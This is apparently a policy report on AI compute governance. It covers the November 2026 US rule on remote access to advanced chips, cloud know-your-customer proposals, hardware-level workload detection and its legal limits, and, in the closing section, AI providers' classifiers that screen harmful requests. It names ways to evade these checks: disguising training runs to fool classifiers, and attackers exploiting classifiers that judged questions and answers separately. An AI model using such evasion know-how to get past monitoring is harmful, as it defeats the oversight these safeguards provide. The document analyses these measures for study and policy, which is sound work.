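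In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and deliberately avoiding the facts doesn't exempt a company. A cloud company that received an order from a missile institute would therefore have had to stop and apply for a licence. But a military customer who expects questions can order through a company whose name doesn't reveal the military connection.

With any other customer, a cloud company could read the customer's website and ask what the model was for. Honest and dishonest developers would both answer "customer service". Even an honest answer might turn out to be wrong, because a language model that answers customers' questions can also summarise intelligence reports, and the developer may sell it to the army a year later. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military intelligence tool on Llama, a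 model that the American company Meta had trained and released for anyone to download. Nobody could have predicted that tool by inspecting Meta's computers during training.

The May 2025 guidance thus depended on a fact that the cloud company usually didn't have and that sometimes did not exist yet.

### What needs a licence now

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026, three days after its release. The main test in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) does not depend on purpose. A company now needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre, anywhere abroad, that will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to a customer headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The bureau attached this condition to the export of the chip, which it already controlled, though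 some summaries, such as AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), loosely describe the rule as treating remote access as an export.

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12,000,000 *aggregate TPP*, which is the total processing performance of all the chips involved, added together. An H200 scores 15,832, so the threshold in H200s is:

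12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data centre can therefore provide up to 757 H200s without crossing the threshold. It would cross it at 758, which is about 95 of the usual eight-chip servers. With the older A100, which scores 4,992, it would cross at 2,404 chips.

That is a lot of computing power for a university but not much for a leading AI company. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, whose processors are about as fast as the H200's. The same work would take about five months on 757 chips. A company willing to wait that long could train a model like V3 without its supplier needing a licence, but it would fall far behind competitors that train on tens of thousands of chips.

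Shenzhen University's purchase was smaller still. At an assumed $2 an hour per chip, its budget would have rented one eight-chip server for about ten weeks. Such a server has about 1% of the computing power that triggers the licence requirement. It is less clear whether the computing power used by a hundred small Chinese customers sharing a data centre would be counted together. The bureau refers to computing power for "an entity" in one passage and for "companies" in another. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and how computing power is counted toward it as key issues for the industry to raise.

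Several provisions are there to stop companies from getting around the main test:

- **Ultimate parent.** A customer counts as Chinese if the company at the top of its ownership chain has its headquarters in China. A Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba is therefore a Chinese customer.
- **Linked data centres.** An operator must add up computing power across sites that are networked to share resources and balance work as one system. It can't avoid the threshold by putting 400 H200s in each of two connected buildings.
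- **Later changes of use.** If a data centre takes on large Chinese customers after the chips arrive, its owner or operator must get a licence, even if it had no part in the original export.
- **Existing services.** A data centre that was already above the threshold has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if it wants to continue. Otherwise it may "face future export restrictions".

The ultimate-parent test already applied to sales of advanced chips anywhere in the world, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. The November rule extends it from the company that owns the chips to the company that rents them.

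Because of the provision on later changes, the rule relies less on the exporter's prediction of how a buyer will use the chips. A data-centre operator knows who its customers are because it bills them. The US has less power over an operator in Malaysia than over an exporter in California, but the operator will want newer chips in a few years, and the threat of export restrictions makes its access to them depend on its conduct now.

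Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the bureau considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. This part of the rule is closer to the older country limits. It mainly concerns smuggling and doesn't depend on who rents the chips.

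The bureau issued all this as an interim final rule, which applies while the public comments on it. Comments are due by 19 January 2027, about a month before the deadline for existing services.

### Four customers

Suppose four customers each want to rent 1,000 H200s in Japan, which is not one of the five countries. Two are Chinese companies and two are from a country that the US has no quarrel with. In each pair, one customer wants to train a model that helps design missiles, and the other a model that translates novels.

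| Customer | Model | May 2025 guidance | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Missile design | Licence if the supplier knows the purpose | Licence |
| Chinese | Novels | No licence | Licence |
| Not Chinese | Missile design | Not covered | Not covered |
| Not Chinese | Novels | Not covered | Not covered |

Other US export rules on weapons may still apply to the third customer if the supplier learns what the model is for. But the remote-access rule gives the supplier no reason to find out. It also treats the two Chinese customers the same, although one of them is harmless.

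The May 2025 guidance seems more precise than the new rule only because the table gives each model's purpose. A supplier who couldn't tell a missile-design model from a translation model would have served both. The new rule makes the opposite error by requiring a licence for both, and the supplier can apply it with a company register and a count of chips.

The translator may still get its chips. The bureau has promised to review applications case by case, and its officials can consider purpose then. Like the second check on flagged accounts described at the start of this report, this review helps only if it uses different facts from the first check. Officials may have some because, unlike a cloud company, they can ask intelligence agencies about a customer. If they have only the applicant's own description of the model, they know no more than the cloud company did.

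In one case, whether the supplier needs a licence depends on what the customer computes. The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show someone, because the bureau says they do not pose the same threat to national security. A Chinese shopping site can therefore rent thousands of H200s to recommend shoes, but its supplier needs a licence if the site uses them for a chatbot. The site could switch the same chips from one job to the other overnight. For these customers, the supplier therefore has to know what the chips are used for, which the rest of the rule lets it ignore.

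### Is computing power the harm or a proxy for it?

The Commerce Department may have stopped regulating by purpose because nobody could verify it. The dangers that the bureau lists are all uses, including better weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and "weaponized disinformation". Where a customer is headquartered and how much it rents are only fairly crude proxies for those uses. Most of what Chinese companies do with rented chips is presumably ordinary business, and a harmful job can be small. Running a finished model to write disinformation might take a few servers, which any Chinese customer can still rent.

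The other reading is that the rule targets the right thing. Much of the danger from a very capable model is that, once it exists, someone can turn it to new uses. A company that trains such a model to translate novels, whatever else it intended, has also produced much of what it would need for a cyber-attack. Inspecting the training job would then add little, because even a correct answer about its purpose would soon be out of date. The bureau somewhat supports this reading when it writes that it wants to undermine the ability of companies in countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips.

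The treatment of linked data centres fits the second reading well. Training chips constantly exchange results, so a customer can't easily split a training job among unconnected sites, but it can easily split the work of running a finished model because each user's question can be handled separately. A Chinese company could rent 700 H200s at each of ten unconnected data centres, 7,000 in all, without any site crossing the threshold. The rule therefore restricts training much more than use. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train at home and run their models abroad.

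The recommender exemption fits the first reading better, because it implies that officials care about the workload when they think they can identify it. It doesn't rule out the second reading, since building a recommender system does little to help anyone develop a weapon.

The January 2026 rule that opened the way for H200 sales to China is harder to reconcile with the second reading. The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews sales to customers inside China case by case, but by default refuses sales of the same chips to a Chinese company's operations elsewhere. If the harm is access to computing power, the rule should be stricter on sales inside China, because the US can cut off a Chinese company's access to a data centre in Malaysia by pressuring the operator but has almost no control over chips in Shanghai.

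On balance, the second reading is the better defence of the rule for training large models, but it hardly applies to smaller workloads. Even for training, it depends on the claim that a powerful model is dangerous in the hands of any Chinese company, however innocent. US officials base that claim on China's policy of military-civil fusion. Facts about the workload matter little to someone who accepts the claim, but anyone who doubts it will think that most of the companies affected are false positives.

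The location of a company's headquarters is also better evidence of who can control it than of what it intends to do. The Chinese government can put pressure on a company in Beijing, and on its subsidiaries, in ways it can't on a company in Oslo. But founders can move a headquarters, and a company in Singapore may have a Chinese owner who doesn't appear in its papers. The bureau expects suppliers to look for direct and indirect ownership or control, which is harder than checking an address. If the test works for a few years, more companies will probably restructure to pass it.

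### Suppliers go further than the rule

Within a week, some companies that sell Nvidia chips had adopted a stricter policy of their own. They told *neoclouds*, firms that rent out AI computing power, that they would supply no chips if any of the capacity went to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report based on two unnamed people and relayed by Stan (2026) in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*. Nvidia had drawn the line at customers who rent out more than half their chips to Chinese firms.

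These limits lead to very different results. A neocloud with 10,000 H200s that rents 500 of them to Chinese customers would not need a licence, because those 500 add up to about 7.9 million TPP, well under the government's threshold. It would also be far below Nvidia's limit, at 5% of its chips, but the sellers would still refuse to supply it. If it rented 4,000 chips to Chinese customers, it would stay within Nvidia's limit but exceed the government's threshold more than fivefold.

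A seller has good reasons to be stricter than the law. It can't see a neocloud's customer list, and the list may change after delivery. It may face an investigation if it sells to the wrong neocloud, and it loses little by selling to someone else, because demand for the chips is high. A ban on all Chinese customers is also simpler to write into a contract than a limit measured in aggregate TPP. Such a ban hurts small Chinese customers, whom the government had chosen not to restrict, and the neoclouds that served them.

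Nanos and colleagues describe the effects further along the supply chain. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and Dell and Super Micro told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Banks paused loans for related projects. Stan adds that thousands of B300s, a newer Nvidia chip, have come up for sale, many originally meant for data centres with Chinese customers. B300 rental prices fell by about 7% in a month, although part of that month came before the rule.

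AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. The rule therefore had a large effect very quickly, but the delayed business may resume once licences arrive. The total also doesn't measure how much of the lost computing would have been harmful. China has threatened countermeasures.

Data centres that served Chinese customers before November also worry that the government will treat those earlier rentals as violations. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's assertions about their legal status "significant but contestable". An operator who had read the government's 2009 and 2014 advice could reasonably have thought that the export rules didn't cover renting out computing power. If the government now treats some of those rentals as violations, operators will learn that following its published advice is not always safe, and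 they may become even quicker to refuse customers.

### Who wrote the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the National Security Council and the Treasury had written the rule and directed its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, responded, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Stan (2026) reports both statements in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*.

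None of the agencies has publicly contradicted the bureau's account, and none has explained why it did not write the rule. The timing suggests some political urgency, since Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. (He was back in the job by early December.) Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to that scandal.

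It matters who wrote the rule because the bureau's staff have to run the system, and they will decide which data centres count as linked and which customers get licences. Companies normally ask a rule's drafters for help with unclear passages, but these drafters work in other departments.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The rule also leaves a gap inside the United States. It applies when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad, so it doesn't cover a chip that never leaves the country. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may still build a data centre in the United States and use it from China. The company could then run the same model on the same chips without the supplier exporting anything.

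Congress has been considering a bill that would close this gap. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that the bill would let the bureau regulate foreigners' use of controlled items through the internet or a cloud service. The bureau could then set conditions without an export, and the chip's location would matter much less. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026. A Senate version's sponsors include the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Ron Wyden, but it had not become law by early December.

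The bill is less urgent now that the November rule covers the rentals in Southeast Asia that worried Congress most. The rule may also make the gap in the United States more attractive to Chinese developers. A developer who can no longer rent 5,000 chips in Malaysia might look for them in Texas, where the US government could at least send inspectors or obtain a court order.

If the bill passes, Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access*, expects American cloud companies to need stronger customer verification and records of individual transactions. A credit card and an email address are enough to open many cloud accounts, and neither reveals where the customer's parent company has its headquarters.

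## Identity checks and workload monitoring in the cloud

A cloud company can monitor how its chips are used more easily than a chip exporter can. The chips stay in the company's own buildings, and the company bills for every hour of use and can cut off a customer at any time. For *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues read providers' privacy policies and interviewed several companies to find out what providers record.

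| Kind of record | Examples | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, card, internet addresses | Much of it |
| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Hardly or not at all |
| Group of machines | Power use, network traffic between machines | Partly, by changing the job, which probably slows it down |
| Single machine | How busy each chip and its memory are | Partly, by changing the job, which probably slows it down |
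| Workload | Code, data, training settings | Providers don't normally collect it |

A cloud provider's most reliable records are about its machines. The provider can be almost certain that an account used 400 chips for nine days and still have a false name for the person who opened it. Code and data would reveal much more about a job, but providers have deliberately limited their own ability to see them.

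### Encryption, contracts and confidential computing

*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a student article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, describes how Amazon, Microsoft and Google limit their own access to customer data. All three encrypt stored data or let customers do so, and customers can keep the keys themselves. Someone who steals a disk, or a curious employee with access to one, then cannot read the data on it.

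However, a computer normally has to decrypt data to work on it, and whoever runs the machine could in principle read it then. *Confidential computing* prevents this. The processor runs the job in an isolated area called a trusted execution environment, and the hardware blocks access by anyone else, including the company that owns the machine. A hospital might use this to keep patient records private while training a model on them.

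Contracts also limit when providers can look at customer content. Amazon promises not to use or look at it without consent unless the law requires it. Microsoft denies its staff access by default and says it builds no backdoors for governments. Google's terms are less explicit. A court order can override a promise like Amazon's, but a provider can't comply with an order for an encryption key it has never had.

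### Know-your-customer checks and the four roles

In 2023, US cloud companies had no duty to verify their customers' identities before renting them advanced AI chips. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed such a duty, modelled on the *know your customer* (KYC) rules for banks.

Under the plan, the government would set a threshold for the total number of operations a customer uses. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they could convert their bills into operations and check customers before those customers reached the threshold. They would collect proof of incorporation and the names of directors and *beneficial owners* (the people who ultimately own or control a company), and compare these with official registers. They would also ask in general terms what the computing was for, and report customers who matched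 a government "high-risk" profile. Warning signs would include unclear funding and a request for far more computing power than the best current models need.

Egan and Heim suggested requiring identity checks starting at about the amount of computing used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, at an estimated cost of $50 million. Only a handful of models would have reached that threshold. Egan and Heim preferred the checks to a blanket ban on Chinese customers. The US rule of November 2026 comes close to such a ban for large rentals.

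They acknowledged that the scheme would miss smaller models, including some that already raised concerns about chemical weapons. Providers would also struggle to verify a customer's stated purpose. A customer could split a large project among several providers, and American competition law might limit what those providers could share with one another.

Heim and colleagues developed the idea the following year and gave providers four roles. As *securers*, they would protect models and data from theft. As *record keepers*, they would store information about customers and their chip use, so that investigators could trace a harmful model to its developer. As *verifiers*, they would check what customers told them. As *enforcers*, they would refuse or withdraw computing power.

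The verifier's role is the most demanding. Suppose a developer rents 20,000 chips and says it is training ten small models, none big enough to need reporting. The provider can check this claim against the traffic between machines. If the chips form ten groups that rarely communicate with each other, the traffic supports the claim. Constant traffic among all 20,000 chips would suggest one large model, and the provider could then ask the developer for an explanation.

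A cloud verifier would know a great deal about the machines but rather little about the client's work, unlike one of Kraakman's chaperones. Heim and colleagues judged that providers could already keep the records and close accounts, and could probably identify large training jobs. Providers could not check the details of a customer's code or data without reading them.

### Telling what kind of job is running

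Billing records give an upper limit on a job's size. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 chips for ten days, and each can perform at most 989 trillion operations per second. Ten days is 864,000 seconds, so the most the customer can have used is:

1,000 × 989 trillion × 864,000 ≈ 8.5 × 10^23 operations

The real figure will be lower than this maximum, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. But the provider can rule out anything above the maximum without knowing what the customer did.

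The provider can use the training cycle to tell what type of job is running. In training, the model processes some data, the chips calculate how to change its weights to reduce its errors, and then they update the weights. A finished model answering questions needs only the processing step. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, point out that calculating the weight changes takes about twice as much work as processing the data. Training therefore uses about three times as much energy as answering questions for the same amount of text.

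Researchers tested whether nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use, can be used to tell training from other work. Their data came from 1,404 runs on nine chip models, with readings taken once a second. Their classifier was 98.2% accurate and wrongly labelled about 3% of the other work as training. On undisguised jobs, accuracy stayed above 99% even on a chip model the classifier had not learned from. Accuracy fell, in some cases sharply, when the researchers disguised training as something else.

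A provider watching a customer can trust such readings because it controls the machines, but a government watching the provider can't, since the provider's software could report false numbers. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, therefore clamped a sensor around the power cable of one Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, other AI work and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy, including on AI models that were not in its training data. The weight update was especially easy to recognise, appearing as a short dip in power.

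Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method that doesn't need examples of forbidden work. The operator declares what work a chip will do, an inspector records the current the chip draws while doing it, and software later flags any current that looks different. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But Kimpson used only one chip and a small model. The method can also fail if the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is recording, because the software may learn to treat training as normal.

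These are good results for one chip, but a data centre has many. At one false alarm per 8.8 hours, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 a day, though this rate is imprecise because it is based on a single alarm. An inspector looking for a very large training job could safely ignore most isolated alarms, since such a job should trigger alarms on thousands of chips at once, but this approach would not help find a job that uses only 25 chips.

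In 2024, Heim and colleagues reviewed classifiers that reached about 95% accuracy. They warned that a 5% error rate might still be too high, given what could happen to a customer whom a provider wrongly reported.

A correct label also gives little information about harm. Training a model is legal, and most companies that do it have no bad intentions. None of the three studies tried to identify what a model was learning. A model that designs proteins can have the same basic structure as one that translates novels, and both go through the same training cycle.

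### Two thresholds in one executive order

In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI told developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as those of DNA and proteins. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the two thresholds are still a useful test of what a cloud company can know.

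Suppose each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations per second, about 40% of the H200's maximum for 16-bit numbers. Then 25,000 chips perform 10^19 operations per second, and 25 chips perform 10^16.

| Chips | Time to reach 10^26 operations | Time to reach 10^23 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 116 days | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| 25 | 317 years | 116 days |

At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, reaching the higher threshold costs about $139 million. Few organisations can spend that much on one model, and a provider will know nearly all of those that do. At the same rate, reaching the lower threshold costs about $139,000, which a university laboratory or a small company can afford.

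A provider can check the higher threshold without knowing anything about content. It multiplies chips by hours, allows for idle time and can tell roughly whether a customer could have crossed the threshold. The same calculation works at the lower threshold of 10^23, but there the provider also has to know whether the data was mainly biological. A customer with 25,000 chips could train a model that crosses the lower threshold in an afternoon between two other jobs, while a job on 25 chips would look like thousands of others.

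The provider could report every job above the lower threshold. Suppose 2,000 customers a year run jobs between 10^23 and 10^26 operations, and 20 of them use mainly biological data. The government would get 1,980 unwanted reports along with the 20 it wanted. The provider could instead ask customers what data they use, but dishonest ones could lie. The May 2025 guidance on chip rentals had the same weakness.

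Even the right 20 reports would mostly concern people developing medicines or studying evolution. Biological data is only a proxy for the danger that someone might use the model to design a pathogen. The provider doesn't know whether the training data is biological, which it needs to know to follow the rule, and the government would still need to know what the model was for to decide whether anything was wrong.

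Splitting a job between providers can defeat either threshold. If two providers each supply half the computing for a model that takes 1.5 × 10^23 operations to train, both will record a total below the lower threshold. Heim and colleagues recommend recording how fast a customer uses computing power as well as the total, because an unusually high rate can reveal that a job is part of a larger project. This should work better for detecting a customer who uses 12,500 chips at each provider than one who uses a dozen.

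### The rule proposed in January 2024

The US government came close to requiring identity checks across the whole cloud industry. The effort began after investigators discovered in 2020 that a group linked to Russia had broken into US government networks, partly through Microsoft's cloud services. In January 2021, shortly before leaving office, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers. The work stalled under Biden until his 2023 order on AI added a duty to report large training runs by foreigners.

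The department proposed a rule covering both on 29 January 2024. Allison and Triolo (2024) explain in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* that providers would have to collect names, addresses, payment details, phone numbers and internet addresses, and identify beneficial owners. If a provider learned that a foreign customer was training a large model that could help with cyber-attacks, it would have to report on the model, the customer's security practices, and the expected dates and amount of computing. The government could order the provider to close a dangerous customer's account or refuse to open one.

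The rule also covered foreign resellers of American cloud services. According to the law firm Clifford Chance (2024), providers would have to certify their checks to the department every year and could face civil or criminal penalties for breaking the rule.

The trade group i2Coalition (2024) objected that the list of covered services had no coherent scope and that the rule didn't make clear which identity checks would be enough. It also said the department had misunderstood which companies have access to customer information. A provider that faces criminal penalties under a vague standard has good reason to refuse customers it has doubts about, as banks did with adult websites and games.

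Allison and Triolo doubted that providers could verify much of what they had to report. A provider can see how many chips a customer uses, but it would probably have to take the customer's word about safety tests and past security breaches. They also expected trouble with allies. French AI experts had already warned President Macron that the plan threatened trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance". The rule relied on a 1970s law that gives presidents emergency economic powers, and a court might decide that the government had exceeded those powers.

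Lu objects that the proposal covered models with "capabilities that could be used" in malicious cyber activity without explaining how a provider should recognise them. A provider that only rents out machines may never see the model run.

Most of these objections are stronger against checking every foreign customer than against checking only the largest ones. A hacker who needs one small server for a week can use a stolen card and someone else's passport. Heim and colleagues note that a presidential advisory committee had criticised the broad checks as ineffective against such people. A company that wants 25,000 chips for four months has to negotiate a contract and find more than $100 million, so the provider has time to ask questions and much more to check. The customer may still hide its owner behind a shell company.

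The Commerce Department aimed to finish the rule by the end of 2024. Lu still described it as a draft in autumn 2025, and its status since then is unclear. Revoking Biden's order removed the basis for the reports on AI training but left Trump's 2021 order on customer identity in place. The proposal also relied on the national emergency on cyber-attacks, which Trump extended in March 2026 until 1 April 2027, according to PRIA's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026). The government therefore still has emergency powers it could use for identity checks.

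### What banks' experience suggests

Supporters of KYC for the cloud often point to banks, which must identify their customers, monitor transactions and report suspicious ones, but Egan and Heim's own account of that system is mixed.

The US began requiring banks to report large cash transactions in the early 1970s but barely enforced the rule for more than a decade, and few banks complied. In 1985 the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000, and reports from banks rose sharply. Customers also became more evasive, and some split their cash into smaller amounts to avoid the reports required for transactions above $10,000 in a day. Congress made this "structuring" a crime, but because the threshold is public, people still know what amount to stay below.

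The system has become expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial companies spent $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in the US in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. The 2024 federal budget gave $229 million to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, the agency that receives the banks' reports. The industry's US spending in 2022 was nearly 180 times that amount.

Those figures measure effort, which is much easier to measure than the amount of crime it prevents. The number of suspicious-activity reports is a poor guide because banks have reason to report anything odd. A bank risks a fine if it fails to report a criminal but loses little by reporting an honest customer. Estimates of the share of criminal money that governments intercept are also unreliable, because criminals don't publish their total income.

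A defender of KYC can reply that a report nobody reads today may identify a suspect in three years, and that criminals deterred from using banks by the checks don't appear in any statistics. Heim and colleagues similarly argue that cloud records could help investigators trace a harmful model after an incident. I find this the most convincing argument for keeping records, but it is a weaker argument for sending them all to the government.

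The comparison with banks also favors a high threshold over a low one. Banks have to check almost everybody, so even a careful system produces many false positives. Few customers can afford 10^26 operations, so a provider could investigate each of them thoroughly. At 10^23, the provider would have many ordinary customers and few resources for each, much like a bank. Any fixed threshold also covers more customers as computing gets cheaper, so Egan and Heim wanted the government to review it regularly.

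If a small café deposits $80,000 in cash every week, its bank can see from its own records that something is wrong, because the deposits are far larger than a small café's sales. Cloud companies lack this advantage because a dangerous training run may leave exactly the same record as a harmless one.

### When monitoring becomes a government search

To get better information, a government could order providers to inspect their customers' workloads. Lu argues that in the US this may violate the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches by the government. The amendment doesn't restrict a company that looks through its customers' files for its own reasons, so whether a search is constitutional depends largely on why the provider is looking.

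American courts have considered this in cases about images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online companies to report such images if they find them, but not to search for them. Several appeals courts have held that companies that search voluntarily are acting for themselves rather than for the government. In one case, the court accepted Facebook's statement that it had an independent business purpose for searching.

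Lu thinks the 2024 proposal would probably have passed the same test, because providers had to report only what they already knew. But if a law made them inspect training data, a court might treat them as agents of the government. Providers don't appear to inspect this data now and have promised customers that they won't, so they would struggle to claim that they had suddenly started for business reasons.

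Monitoring would still not count as a search in law unless the customer had a reasonable expectation of privacy. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that people have no such expectation in the phone numbers they dial, because they give those numbers to the phone company. Lu reasons that the same applies to a cloud customer's payments, internet addresses and chip-hours, but that encrypted data is more like the contents of a locked briefcase. The legal scholar Orin Kerr disagrees. He compares encryption to writing in a foreign language, and the police have always been free to translate a letter they lawfully hold. Lu answers that the Supreme Court has since given more protection to digital records, especially those on and from mobile phones.

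If a provider's software flags a training run that nobody at the company examines, an official who then opens the customer's data may learn more than the company knew. Appeals courts have disagreed about whether opening unreviewed files is a new search when the files are images that software has matched to known abuse images. A flagged training run would be a harder case for the government, because the flag would be a guess about a model rather than a match with a known file.

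Lu also argues that forcing a provider to write software that breaks its own encryption would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Apple made that argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted help unlocking a dead attacker's iPhone. The FBI got in another way, so the court never ruled on it. This argument seems weaker to me than the one about searches, because courts distinguish code that expresses ideas from code that performs a function.

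The Fourth Amendment would obstruct routine inspection more than the investigation of a particular suspect, for which the police can seek a warrant. It may also protect foreign customers, the subject of the 2024 proposal, less than American ones. In 1990 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to a search of a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico, though a search of a foreigner's data on a server in Virginia is a different situation.

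If Lu is right, the government can most easily demand the records that providers already keep, which are enough to apply the 10^26 threshold. The data needed to determine whether the 10^23 threshold applies is the data the Constitution is most likely to protect. Lu acknowledges that compute rules become less useful as regulators receive less information.

### Proving a fact without showing the data

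Confidential computing, which prevents the provider from seeing inside a customer's job, might also let the customer prove one fact about the job without revealing the rest. The customer and the provider would agree on a small program that checks whether more than half of the training data is biological. The customer would run the program in the protected part of the processor. The chip would use a secret key to sign the result and a digital fingerprint of the program, so the provider could confirm that the agreed program had produced the answer. The provider would learn only whether the share was above half.

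A dishonest customer could show the program one set of data and train on another. To prevent this, the training job would also have to run in a protected area and confirm that its data had the same fingerprint. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers had not yet fully tested such methods in commercial use, and that proofs about training were less advanced than proofs about finished models. The method also needs the customer's cooperation, although a provider could require a proof from anyone renting more than a certain amount of computing.

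Lu mentions another option, software built into the chip that reports how much computing a customer used and where. Power sensors like Gargiulo and Kulp's reveal less than direct access to data, but they aren't perfectly private. Gargiulo and Kulp note that attackers have used physical signals from chips to recover the design and weights of AI models. An inspector could reduce the risk by keeping only the classifier's result and deleting the recording.

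A reliable proof would settle whether the lower threshold applied to a job, but it would not show the job's purpose. A laboratory that truthfully reports training on virus proteins may be designing a vaccine. To judge the purpose, officials would need information about the laboratory, such as who funds it, what it has published and whether anyone independent has reviewed the project.

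## AI services and security requests from defenders and attackers

A company that runs an AI model for customers can see the content that a cloud company usually can't. Most business customers reach the model through an *API*, an interface that lets their software send text to the model and receive answers. The model needs readable text, so the company receives every request in full, with any attached files. If the customer uses the model as an *agent*, which runs commands by itself and reads the results, the company receives those results too. The company also knows which account sent each request, when, and how many others that account has sent.

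When an AI agent tests a web server for weaknesses, the company providing the agent will probably have the server's address, the commands the agent ran, the flaws it found and any files it opened. No card network or chip exporter gets nearly as much information. But the company doesn't know whether the server's owner agreed to the test.

Escape, a firm that sells security testing, gives the typical dual-use example of a request to find a broken authorisation check (the code that decides who may open a page or file) and prove that someone could exploit it. Defenders need the proof as much as attackers do because it shows which flaws are worth fixing.

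Content alone settles some cases. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* explains how the company sorts security requests to its Claude models. It blocks work that almost always has a malicious purpose, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, no matter who asks. By default, it also blocks dual-use work, such as exploiting a flaw or building attack tools, but defenders can apply to have those blocks lifted.

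### A classifier on each exchange

The first layer of monitoring is a *classifier*, a model that scores each exchange for signs of a forbidden category. Anthropic described its best-known version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The "constitution" is a set of written rules that, for example, allow Claude to help with college chemistry homework but not with making chemical weapons. Anthropic generated artificial conversations from the rules and trained the classifiers on them.

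Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares that system with its 2026 successor:

| | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 0.38% | 0.05% |

The 2025 classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get past Claude's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, but they took a lot of compute to run, and they judged questions and answers separately, which attackers learned to exploit. The new system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), judges both together and relies mostly on a first check that needs much less compute. This check, a *linear probe*, is a weighted sum of numbers that Claude already computes while writing its answer. If the sum is high enough, a separate language model reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe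 at 0.55 and the second model at 0.45.

Anthropic ran the new system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on 1 December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second model, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. At those rates, the second model would check about 550,000 of every 10 million queries, and the system would flag 5,000 for refusal.

The 0.05% in the paper covers every query the system flagged. Some of those may have been harmful, so the rate of wrong refusals was at most 0.05%, though Anthropic describes them all as refusals of harmless queries. The month of traffic can't show how many harmful queries got through. Evidence on that comes from hired testers, who spent about 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness.

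Cunningham and colleagues also found that the probe's and the separate model's errors were more independent of each other than the errors of two separate models, which makes the second check more useful. However, the probe measures how Claude processes the request, so it adds no information about the person who sent it.

That matters little for the requests these classifiers target, which concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Hardly anyone has an innocent reason to want detailed instructions for making a nerve agent. Security requests are different, because thousands of people break into computers for a living with the owners' permission.

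In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers that covered security, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model. When they flagged a request, the older model Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and the user got a notice. In early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure isn't comparable with the 0.05%, since a session can contain many requests and the new classifiers covered far more subjects. But Anthropic acknowledged that it had tuned the classifiers cautiously and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests.

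Handing a request to an older model harms an honest user less than refusing it, so it can make sense to flag more requests. If a wrong handover has a weight of 0.2 instead of 1, and a missed harm still has a weight of 19, the threshold for flagging a group falls from 5% to about 1%. But an attacker might get some help from the older model, which would raise the threshold again.

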